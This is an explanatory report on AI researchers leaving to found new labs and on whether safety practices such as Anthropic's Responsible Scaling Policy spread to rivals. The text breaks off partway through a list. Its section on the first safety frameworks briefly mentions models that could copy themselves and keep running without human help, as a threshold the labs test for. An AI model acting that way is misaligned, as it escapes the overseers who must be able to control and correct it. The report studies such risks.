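# Breakaway AI labs and the spread of safety culture

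## Who left to found new AI labs, and why?

Several frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level that exists, began when researchers left another frontier lab. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). A breakaway lab is an AI company founded mainly by researchers who left an existing lab to build advanced models themselves. Anthropic is the main example. Its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and its chief executive has since said that he could no longer trust OpenAI's leaders. Other groups started Mistral and xAI in 2023, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

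Many of these people believe that advanced AI could do great harm, either because someone uses it to build a weapon or because its makers lose control of it. Some of them gave that belief as a reason for leaving, so people have argued for years about whether Anthropic's founders spread a more careful way of working through the industry or mainly added one more competitor.

### Safety culture and safety practices

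The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. A group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their report on the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The term caught on, but people in the industry disagreed about what it meant. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined it as the attitudes and characteristics, of an organisation and its people, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The experts wrote that a plant operator's policy should put safety above production and project schedules whenever they conflict, and that large operators should have independent safety units that report to senior management.

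The experts distrusted checklists. They wrote that good practices are essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". They expected everyone in the industry to protest that they already did all this, so they added a long list of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide what an AI company does when safety conflicts with speed or profit. A safety practice is a concrete procedure, such as a published risk policy, a test before a model's release, or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A company can copy the practice without the culture. Its staff can write a risk policy in a few months by reading a rival's, and its executives can still approve a model with a bad test result to keep a launch date. The number of published policies is therefore poor evidence about culture. Nobody can inspect attitudes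 directly, so nuclear experts advised looking for tangible signs of them. For AI companies, useful signs probably include how much computing power the safety staff get, who can stop a release, which launches were delayed and who resigned.

### OpenAI, 2015

OpenAI was partly a reaction to Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages, most of which came out through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. A month later Altman proposed a lab whose technology would belong to a foundation, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk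 felt more strongly about Google's lab, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces its founding statement, which describes a nonprofit that would work for humanity's benefit without needing to earn a financial return. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) lists Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the investor Peter Thiel among its backers, and Ilya Sutskever, a star researcher at Google, among its engineers. OpenAI fits the definition of a breakaway lab only loosely, because although Sutskever left Google, his co-founder Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe, and several others were not long out of university.

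Competition shaped OpenAI from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a "massive" counteroffer, and Brockman later recorded that the lab had raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 the day after it opened. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in court papers told Musk that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right policy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

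The founders' fear of one person controlling the technology also came to apply to one of their own. In the summer of 2017 they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, told him that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on a firm guarantee that no single person would have absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work. That September Sutskever reminded Musk that he had worried Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, might create "an AGI dictatorship" (quoted in The Tech Emails' index of the court papers), and objected to a structure that would let Musk do the same. Musk left early in 2018.

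OpenAI's next problem was money. In July 2017, Sutskever had told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and about eight times as many of the specialised chips it used to train its models. In 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

### How Anthropic left OpenAI

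Dario Amodei came to OpenAI from Google in 2016 and rose to vice president of research. He led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that ChatGPT descends from. His sister Daniela joined later and became vice president of safety and policy. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario was leaving with a handful of colleagues for a project that would probably concentrate "less on product development and more on research". The announcement was friendly, with Altman looking forward to years of collaboration and Amodei telling his co-workers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. The project became Anthropic, which opened in 2021.

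The founders have since shifted the emphasis of their explanation. In March 2022, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said the group had wanted to work together on one focused research bet on AI that people could steer, interpret and rely on. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario described a group inside OpenAI who held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought that models would keep improving, almost without end, as they got more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed work of its own.

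By 2025, Dario Amodei was attributing his departure from OpenAI to a loss of faith in the leadership's sincerity. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* covers a podcast interview in which he denied that technical disagreements had caused the break. He said he had run the GPT-3 project, but that people above him made the decisions about governance, safety studies and release. He went further in June 2026 with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). He told her there had been real disagreements over safety, but that those alone were "not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he felt the people in charge were dishonest about their motives and in general. Daniela Amodei has offered a gentler account, telling an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the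 group was "running towards something versus running away from something".

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal give a more complicated account in a 2026 investigation, also carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, based on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It begins one evening in early 2016 in the San Francisco house the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé and a leading figure in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued that the makers of AI had to tell all Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky thought it wiser to go to the government first. Brockman later saw that evening as the root of the difference between the two companies.

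Dario's first bad experience at OpenAI was a round of firings in 2017. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of a staff of 60 lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Dario thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn, an adviser he had hired gave a presentation on how OpenAI might help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, by which he meant the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Dario regarded the idea as close to treason and considered quitting.

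According to Hagey and Jin, Dario agreed to stay after Musk's exit on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Dario then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did the job badly. The next fight was over the language models, which Brockman wanted to work on. Dario wanted to keep him away from them, and Daniela, who was helping to lead the project, offered to step down from that role rather than let him join, so Altman gave way.

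Other quarrels were about status. Dario resented Brockman going on a podcast to discuss OpenAI's charter, because Dario felt he had contributed more to it, and he was angry to learn from slides that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama without him. When Dario became vice president of research in 2019, Altman promised in an email to the board that Dario would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and wrote that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later Altman accused Dario and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When the executives reviewed one another in writing in March 2020, Brockman accused Daniela of inventing bureaucratic processes to get her own way.

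Toward the end of 2020, Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to make the world better by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Within weeks he, Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left OpenAI.

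The memo is the best evidence of what Dario Amodei thought he was doing, because he wrote it before he had a company to promote. But Hagey and Jin give no unit for the percentages, which could refer to staff, money or effort, so nobody could later check whether a company had kept to them. The 25% deserves as much attention as the 75%. Amodei could have proposed a research institute funded by grants, but someone who believes that models improve with computing power, and who wants to study the best ones, needs a great deal of money. His public-good company therefore included a business from the start.

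The two stories fit together better than they first appear to. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that Hagey also finds plenty of evidence for the safety explanation. Some of the quarrels were about safety in a broad sense. Whether to sell AGI to rival nuclear powers is as serious a safety question as any, and a fight over who runs the language models is partly about who decides how to release them. The quarrels over the Obama meeting and the podcast are harder to see as safety disputes, and Hagey and Jin describe no occasion on which Amodei asked for a particular test or delay and Altman refused it. An older press report, quoted in Matuschak's research notes *Anthropic AI*, describes something closer to a policy dispute, tracing the split to disagreements about the group's direction after Microsoft's investment.

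Amodei has a stake in how this story is told, since he competes with Altman for customers and staff. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic speak of their brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. But he was not alone in distrusting Altman. Fortune (2025) relays the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that in 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and that Sutskever, who also still worked there, said much the same. OpenAI's board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days, and an internal investigation later cleared him of charges that he had been manipulative and dishonest. According to Bloomberg's *The Circuit* in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Altman has said that he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company.

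### The labs of 2023 to 2025

Three French researchers started Mistral in Paris in April 2023: Arthur Mensch from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. They wanted to build a leading European AI company and to publish model weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. They did not accuse their old employers of recklessness. *Thinking Machines Lab* (Veeravalli, 2026) reports that Mistral's first model beat a Meta model about twice its size on every benchmark tested that September.

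Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a team of researchers from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He had helped found OpenAI but had become a public critic of it, complaining that it had turned into a closed, profit-seeking business and that its models were too politically correct. He also made an unusual safety argument, that an AI that cared above all about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of it. In March 2023, the month he registered the company, he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

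Safe Superintelligence is the only later lab that made safety its whole stated purpose. Sutskever had joined the board members who fired Altman in November 2023, regretted it within days, and left OpenAI in May 2024. In June he started the company with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, quotes their promise of a business "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" and notes that they did not explain how they would pay for it. When he left OpenAI, Sutskever wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. But Geoffrey Hinton, his former teacher and collaborator, said that Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and that Altman had not.

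Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, saying that she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. All five of her co-founders had worked at OpenAI. One of them, John Schulman, had helped found OpenAI, and another, Lilian Weng, had been a vice president in charge of safety research. By the time of the announcement, Veeravalli writes, the company had about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. Murati named three priorities: helping people adapt AI to their own needs, building strong foundations for more capable models, and open science. People seem to have joined her because they were unhappy with the work they had been doing. A former OpenAI employee said that people who liked research were "being forced to do product".

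The familiar story of researchers leaving a lab they consider careless about safety fits Anthropic reasonably well and Safe Superintelligence in part, but it hardly fits Mistral or Thinking Machines Lab. Musk's motives were a mixture of safety, politics and an old quarrel. Researchers also leave to choose their own projects, to build something in their own country, and because investors will now give well-known scientists a great deal of money to start a lab.

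### What the motive can and cannot tell us

The founders' reasons for leaving help predict what their companies are likely to do. People who gave up senior posts over safety have some reason to keep expensive promises later, and staff who joined them because of safety may hold them to those promises. If the founders left mostly because of a struggle over rank and credit, they would probably have started a company even without safety concerns, and their talk of safety is closer to branding. Michael Froman raised this possibility when he interviewed Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that a cynic would call the mission all marketing.

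But no finding about motives can settle the larger question, which depends on what would have happened if the founders had not started the new lab. That depends on what rivals copied, how fast they reacted and where the money and researchers would otherwise have gone. Amodei's motives in 2020 have little to do with any of this. A sincere founder can still speed up a race by building a better product, and competitors may copy a good policy even if the founder who published it was cynical. Founders' intentions also don't bind a company for long. Altman and Musk set up OpenAI as the careful alternative to Google, but within five years some of its senior researchers had decided that a more careful lab was needed.

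Supporters of the breakaway labs argue that powerful AI is coming in any case, and that people who worry about it do more good running a leading company than as a minority whom someone else can overrule. Such a company, they say, can study the most capable models directly, test safety measures under commercial conditions and publish the ones that work. Its success shows customers, governments and rival executives that caution does not ruin a business, and gives worried employees elsewhere an example to cite to their bosses. Amodei calls the resulting competition a "race to the top". On this view, if the founders had stayed or gone into academia, people who cared less about safety would have built the same technology at about the same time.

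Sceptics point out that every frontier lab needs chips, investors, customers and scarce researchers. A company that must stay near the front to have any influence has to keep releasing stronger models, and its rivals will respond with their own. The founders also take with them the people who might have restrained the old lab. Competitors can easily copy a new lab's safety documents and tests, but its willingness to lose money over safety is harder to copy. The founders come under the same pressure themselves, and eventually begin to see the promises that set them apart as obstacles. On this view, the founders' good intentions may be real, but the main result of their leaving is still another company competing to build stronger models.

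## How could a new lab spread safety practices to its rivals?

People who believe that Anthropic has made the industry safer usually have a chain of events in mind. The founders bring good habits from the old lab or build the new one in deliberate contrast to it. Their company adopts a safeguard and stays in business, which shows that the safeguard is affordable. Rivals adopt something similar because they don't want to lose customers, staff or reputation to a company that looks more responsible. Eventually legislators write the common practice into law, which also binds companies that never adopted it by choice.

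A new lab's safety practices can spread in several ways, which don't all depend on one another. A legislator can borrow one company's policy even if no competitor has adopted it, and a rival can copy a safeguard regardless of the founders' history. But if rivals and legislators both ignore the new lab's practices, those practices affect only its own models.

A new lab could spread safety practices through competition, in what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a race to the bottom, by contrast, companies rush out products without minding the risks. Fortune (2025) reports him saying that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and did so partly to set an example. In The Singju Post's transcript of his conversation with Michael Froman, he says that Anthropic has often led and caused others to follow, but "not always", since other companies sometimes do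 something good that Anthropic copies.

### Anthropic's theory of change

Anthropic (2026) made the argument more specifically in February 2026, when it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and explained what it had hoped the first would achieve. The first RSP, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

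Anthropic hoped the RSP would have four effects. Inside the company, it would be a "forcing function" that led staff to build safeguards sooner, because they could not launch a model without them. Announcing it would also start a race to the top, in which other companies introduced similar policies that might later become industry standards or shape the law. The capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards, were supposed to create agreement about risk. When a model reached one, Anthropic would protect it and then use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. Finally, Anthropic hoped governments would help with safeguards that no company can manage alone, such as protecting a model from hackers who work for a powerful state. It expected the danger to be obvious enough for them to do so by the time models needed such protection.

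Two and a half years later, the company judged that the forcing function and the race to the top had largely worked. It credited the RSP with speeding up its own work on safeguards and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The agreement about risk mostly did not happen, and governments moved slowly.

Anthropic's explanation for the lack of agreement shows a weakness in the idea of leading by evidence. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory and got ambiguous results, and stronger models are already available by the time such a study ends. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty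 made a weak case for asking others to do the same.

A company assessing its own work has an incentive to judge it favorably, so its admissions of failure are more believable than its claims of success. The claim about OpenAI and Google DeepMind rests largely on timing, and three companies under the same public pressure might have published similar documents at about the same time anyway.

Anthropic's account also starts with a written policy, but it doesn't explain why this company in particular should have written it. Supporters have to appeal to the founders to explain that.

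### What founders take with them

For founders to spread good habits, their old lab must have had habits worth keeping, or they must know exactly which of its habits they are rejecting. Enough of the right people must also leave together, and their habits must survive the new lab's growth from about a dozen people to thousands.

Researchers have tested parts of this in other industries by studying spin-offs, companies started by employees who leave an existing firm. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), the sociologist Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, tracing the founders of new firms back to the firms they had left and analysing which firms survived. He proposed that departing lawyers take resources and routines with them, and found that this transfer improved the new firm's chances of survival and worsened the old firm's. He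 linked the size of the effect to the founder's rank at the old firm. Several of Anthropic's founders held senior posts at OpenAI, so the result suggests that they were well placed to build a company that lasted, but it is much weaker evidence about what kind of company they would build.

Phillips studied something closer to culture in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), which used the same population of law firms to test whether founders reproduced the position of women at their old firm. Founders whose former firms had a history of women in leading positions were more likely to start firms that promoted women to prominent positions, while founders from firms where women had mostly held subordinate jobs were less likely to do so. Of all this research, the 2005 study is the best evidence that founders pass on priorities as well as technical skill.

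This evidence is awkward for Anthropic's supporters, however, because Phillips's founders on average reproduced their old firm's practices, good or bad. If the same holds for AI, people who leave a lab because they dislike its priorities should expect to bring some of those priorities with them. Anthropic's founders did bring OpenAI's bet on computing power, along with experience of building and releasing language models. That strengthens the case for a written policy that binds the company's own managers, since the founders could not rely on habit to make them different from OpenAI.

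In *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance* (2004), Rajshree Agarwal and three colleagues studied makers of rigid disk drives from 1977 to 1997. They measured how good each established company was at new technology and at entering new markets early, then looked at which companies produced spin-offs and how those spin-offs did. Spin-offs were more capable and more likely to survive if their parent companies were more capable when the founders left. Companies that were strong in both technology and markets produced fewer spin-offs than companies that were strong in only one. OpenAI roughly fit that pattern in 2020, when it had excellent research and very few products.

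In *Entry by Spinoffs* (2005), Steven Klepper and Sally Sleeper examined records of the types of laser each American producer made from the industry's start in 1961 to 1994. They found that spin-offs tended to begin with lasers similar to those of their parents. For AI, this suggests that a breakaway lab will compete closely with the lab it left, selling similar products to similar customers. The similarity helps safety practices spread, because a rival can't easily dismiss an example set by a company so like itself, but it also makes the competition between them more intense.

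This evidence bears only indirectly on AI safety. Phillips studied firms whose partners ran them in person, which makes inheritance easier than in a company that hires thousands of strangers in a few years. None of the studies measured anything like a willingness to delay a product because it might be dangerous. They are also observational, so some of the resemblance between old and new firms may come from the kind of people each old firm hired in the first place.

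The larger gap is that these researchers studied what passes from an old company to a new one, but Anthropic's influence on the industry depends on practices passing from the new company to its rivals, including the old one. Research on inheritance can make it plausible that Anthropic's founders would build a capable company with some of OpenAI's habits, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would then learn from them.

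### Showing that a safeguard is affordable

Anthropic's clearest demonstration came in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic reported that it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost to the business.

A demonstration like this will persuade no one unless the lab giving it is close to the frontier, because a rival can learn little about the drawbacks of a filter on a strong model from a filter on a weak one.

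Outsiders also need to see how much of a burden the safeguard is, but mostly they see that the company is doing well. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the yearly total that recent sales imply, had passed $19 billion by early March 2026, compared with about $25 billion for OpenAI, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. This is good evidence that Anthropic's kind of caution does not ruin a company, but weaker evidence about any single safeguard, because customers may be buying a good coding tool in spite of its filters. A rival's managers would want to know how many harmless requests the classifiers block and how many engineers it takes to run them.

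Safeguards also have to be cheap enough for one company to afford. Anthropic warns that those for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cites a RAND report that describes protecting models from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A lab can therefore show by example that moderately priced safeguards are affordable, but it can't do that for safeguards a company can't afford alone, which Anthropic expects the most dangerous models to need.

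### Why a rival would match it

Amodei's fullest example of rivals following suit was interpretability, research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He gave it in a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic funded this work for years with no commercial use for it and published the results. Other companies then started their own teams, some because the research inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible. Recruits often joined Anthropic for its interpretability work, and Amodei encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was why. He accepted that such imitation erodes Anthropic's advantage, so the company has to keep finding something new to do.

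The argument works only if customers, recruits or the public notice a safety measure and care about it. A recruit can easily find out whether a company has an interpretability team, and a journalist can check whether it has published a risk policy, but nobody outside can easily tell whether managers took a bad test result seriously. This pressure should spread visible measures faster than invisible ones, which is one more reason to expect safety practices to spread more easily than safety culture.

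Staff also carry safety practices with them when they change labs. VKTR reports that in February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, moved to OpenAI as Head of Preparedness, the top job in its programme on dangerous capabilities. Someone who has worked under Anthropic's rules can bring that experience to OpenAI without a formal agreement between the companies.

Some safety measures leave a company worse off unless its rivals adopt them too. If one lab holds back a powerful model for six months, its competitors can take its customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on cooperation between labs, quotes an earlier description of this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each company believes it is better off defecting. The companies have to make an agreement,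 because one lab setting an example does not solve this problem. But in the United States, an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a breach of antitrust law. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may put labs off, and proposes new laws and official guidance to reassure them.

### From common practice to law

Legislation would solve the problem of companies that refuse to join in. The new lab's example would influence the law only if legislators drew on existing company policies and those policies contained something worth requiring. Anthropic says voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform early AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. The rules require frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

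The rules require companies to publish a certain kind of document, but they don't require every company to adopt Anthropic's thresholds, and a company could probably comply with a much weaker plan. Still, publication gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and a legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary promise. According to Anthropic, discussion of safety had gained little ground in Washington by early 2026, and politicians were more interested in growth and competitiveness.

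### Leading people who don't like you

In late November 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned about three months earlier, raised a different objection in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He still thinks that the company attracts altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he doubts that Anthropic can change other labs while treating them as it does. Once you have alienated the people you hope to influence, he wrote, "it is difficult to lead them by example".

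Zarkesh thinks the hostility comes from how Anthropic justifies building ever stronger models, which is partly by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That is harder to defend if its staff think well of OpenAI, so they have an incentive not to. He includes himself in this. Conversations after he left changed his view of Sam Altman, and he now calls his earlier attitude "far too cynical".

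There is plenty of hostility between Anthropic and its rivals. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced a deal with the department, whose head, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Goldman, Amodei sent his staff a memo that day calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had already accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" over its advertising. The trouble extends beyond OpenAI. In July 2026 the Axios article *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the most isolated of the AI leaders and the only frontier lab that had declined to sign an open letter led by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

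Yet some people at rival companies took Anthropic's side in the same quarrel. As the department's deadline approached, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to back Anthropic's two limits, according to *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic's Pentagon stand in open letter*. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (also quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI soon conceded its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated it to further restrict intelligence agencies' use of its models. Amodei apologised for the memo.

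Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the staff letter influenced the new terms, because the company was also facing public criticism. But OpenAI moved some way towards Anthropic's position within about a week of Amodei calling its executives liars, which suggests that influence doesn't depend on good relations between the companies' leaders. Employees and customers can press a company to match a rival its managers dislike. The two companies have also run safety tests on each other's models, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members share some safety information, though Felstead notes that they have published very few details of how they do so.

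### The planned standards body

The most ambitious cooperation so far is a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint body that would set safety standards for the industry. It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release, with the industry paying most of the cost. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown in AI development, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk.

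The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator but dropped it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang publicly objected, and officials told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. 李 gives this account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing The Information, a technology news site. By late September the labs were planning to go ahead without the government, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

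The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, which might duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

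Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised the plan, accusing the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asking who would get to write the rules. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes set up such bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

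The plan only partly answers Zarkesh. It shows that companies whose leaders dislike one another will still work together when they share an interest, which here may be writing the rules before a government does. But it's poor evidence that Anthropic led by example. The proposal came from Google DeepMind, and the three labs were already talking before Amodei's public call, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported.

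Zarkesh's worry applies more strongly to agreements about slowing down. He argues that any such agreement will leave room for judgement, even with outside inspectors, so each lab must believe that the others are trying to keep to its spirit. In November OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict text, with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. This is among the information labs guard most closely, because it shows how fast the underlying technology is improving. Zarkesh saw the publication as a real peace offering, although he also suspected that limits based on this measure might suit OpenAI commercially. According to EconoTimes, he criticised Amodei for referring to it dismissively.

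The standards authority will run into the same difficulty if it tells a member to delay a model. FINRA can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the business, and a government agency backs it. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet said what enforcement powers the AI authority would have. If it has none, a lab told to delay a model would have to trust its competitors to obey the same kind of order.

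## Which safety practices did other companies take up from Anthropic?

Anthropic's safety framework is the practice most likely to have spread to other companies. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, reports that eleven other companies have since published their own, and that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

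A company that adopted a safety practice after Anthropic didn't necessarily copy it. It also matters whether the company credited Anthropic, whether the two versions share details that separate teams would be unlikely to invent independently, and whether something else, such as a government deadline, would have led the company to adopt the practice anyway.

### The first three frameworks

The RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that might give out some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic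 promised to have protection against theft ready before it trained such a model and protection against misuse ready before it released one. It also promised to pause if its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to protect them.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* three months later, on 18 December 2023. OpenAI graded its models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It planned to grade each model before and after adding safeguards, release it only if the second grade was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described it as OpenAI's responsible scaling policy, "though they don't call it that". The writer liked the structure but worried that a system could kill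 everyone without reaching the critical grade in any area.

Google DeepMind was third, announcing its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's framework (Google DeepMind, 2024). Its thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", cover autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. For example, a model would reach one of them if it could help an amateur carry out a severe cyberattack on national infrastructure. DeepMind postponed deciding which safeguards each level would require. If a model came close to a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either halt work on it or "implement additional protocols". Another post on the same forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

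In all three documents, the company names a dangerous ability, tests for it early, ties it to safeguards, and slows down if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI used the same dollar figure. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and to leave a sixfold safety margin before a threshold. DeepMind planned to test at every sixfold increase in the same measure, also with a margin. The two teams had probably read the same documents or talked to the same people, though they could have arrived at that design separately.

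The nine later frameworks vary more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve for SaferAI, a French non-profit. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the ways a model might cause them. Amazon described its security arrangements in nearly three pages, including its encryption standards. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, thresholds much closer to DeepMind's than to Anthropic's. By then, companies could take up Anthropic's practices indirectly, through other companies' frameworks.

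### Whom the companies credited

OpenAI praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and urged the rest of the industry to do something similar. This seems to describe Anthropic, the only company that had published such a policy, but OpenAI linked to a web page by ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

ARC Evals began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent as METR in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who ran the parent centre, had both left OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders had, but they didn't start a company to build models.

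The page that OpenAI linked to, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy. In it, the staff of ARC Evals said they had been consulting several parties about such policies, and they credited Christiano with much of the idea's content and design. They thought a good policy needed five parts:

- limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to continue
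- the protections needed to contain the risk
- a procedure for catching early warning signs
- a plan for responding, including a readiness to pause
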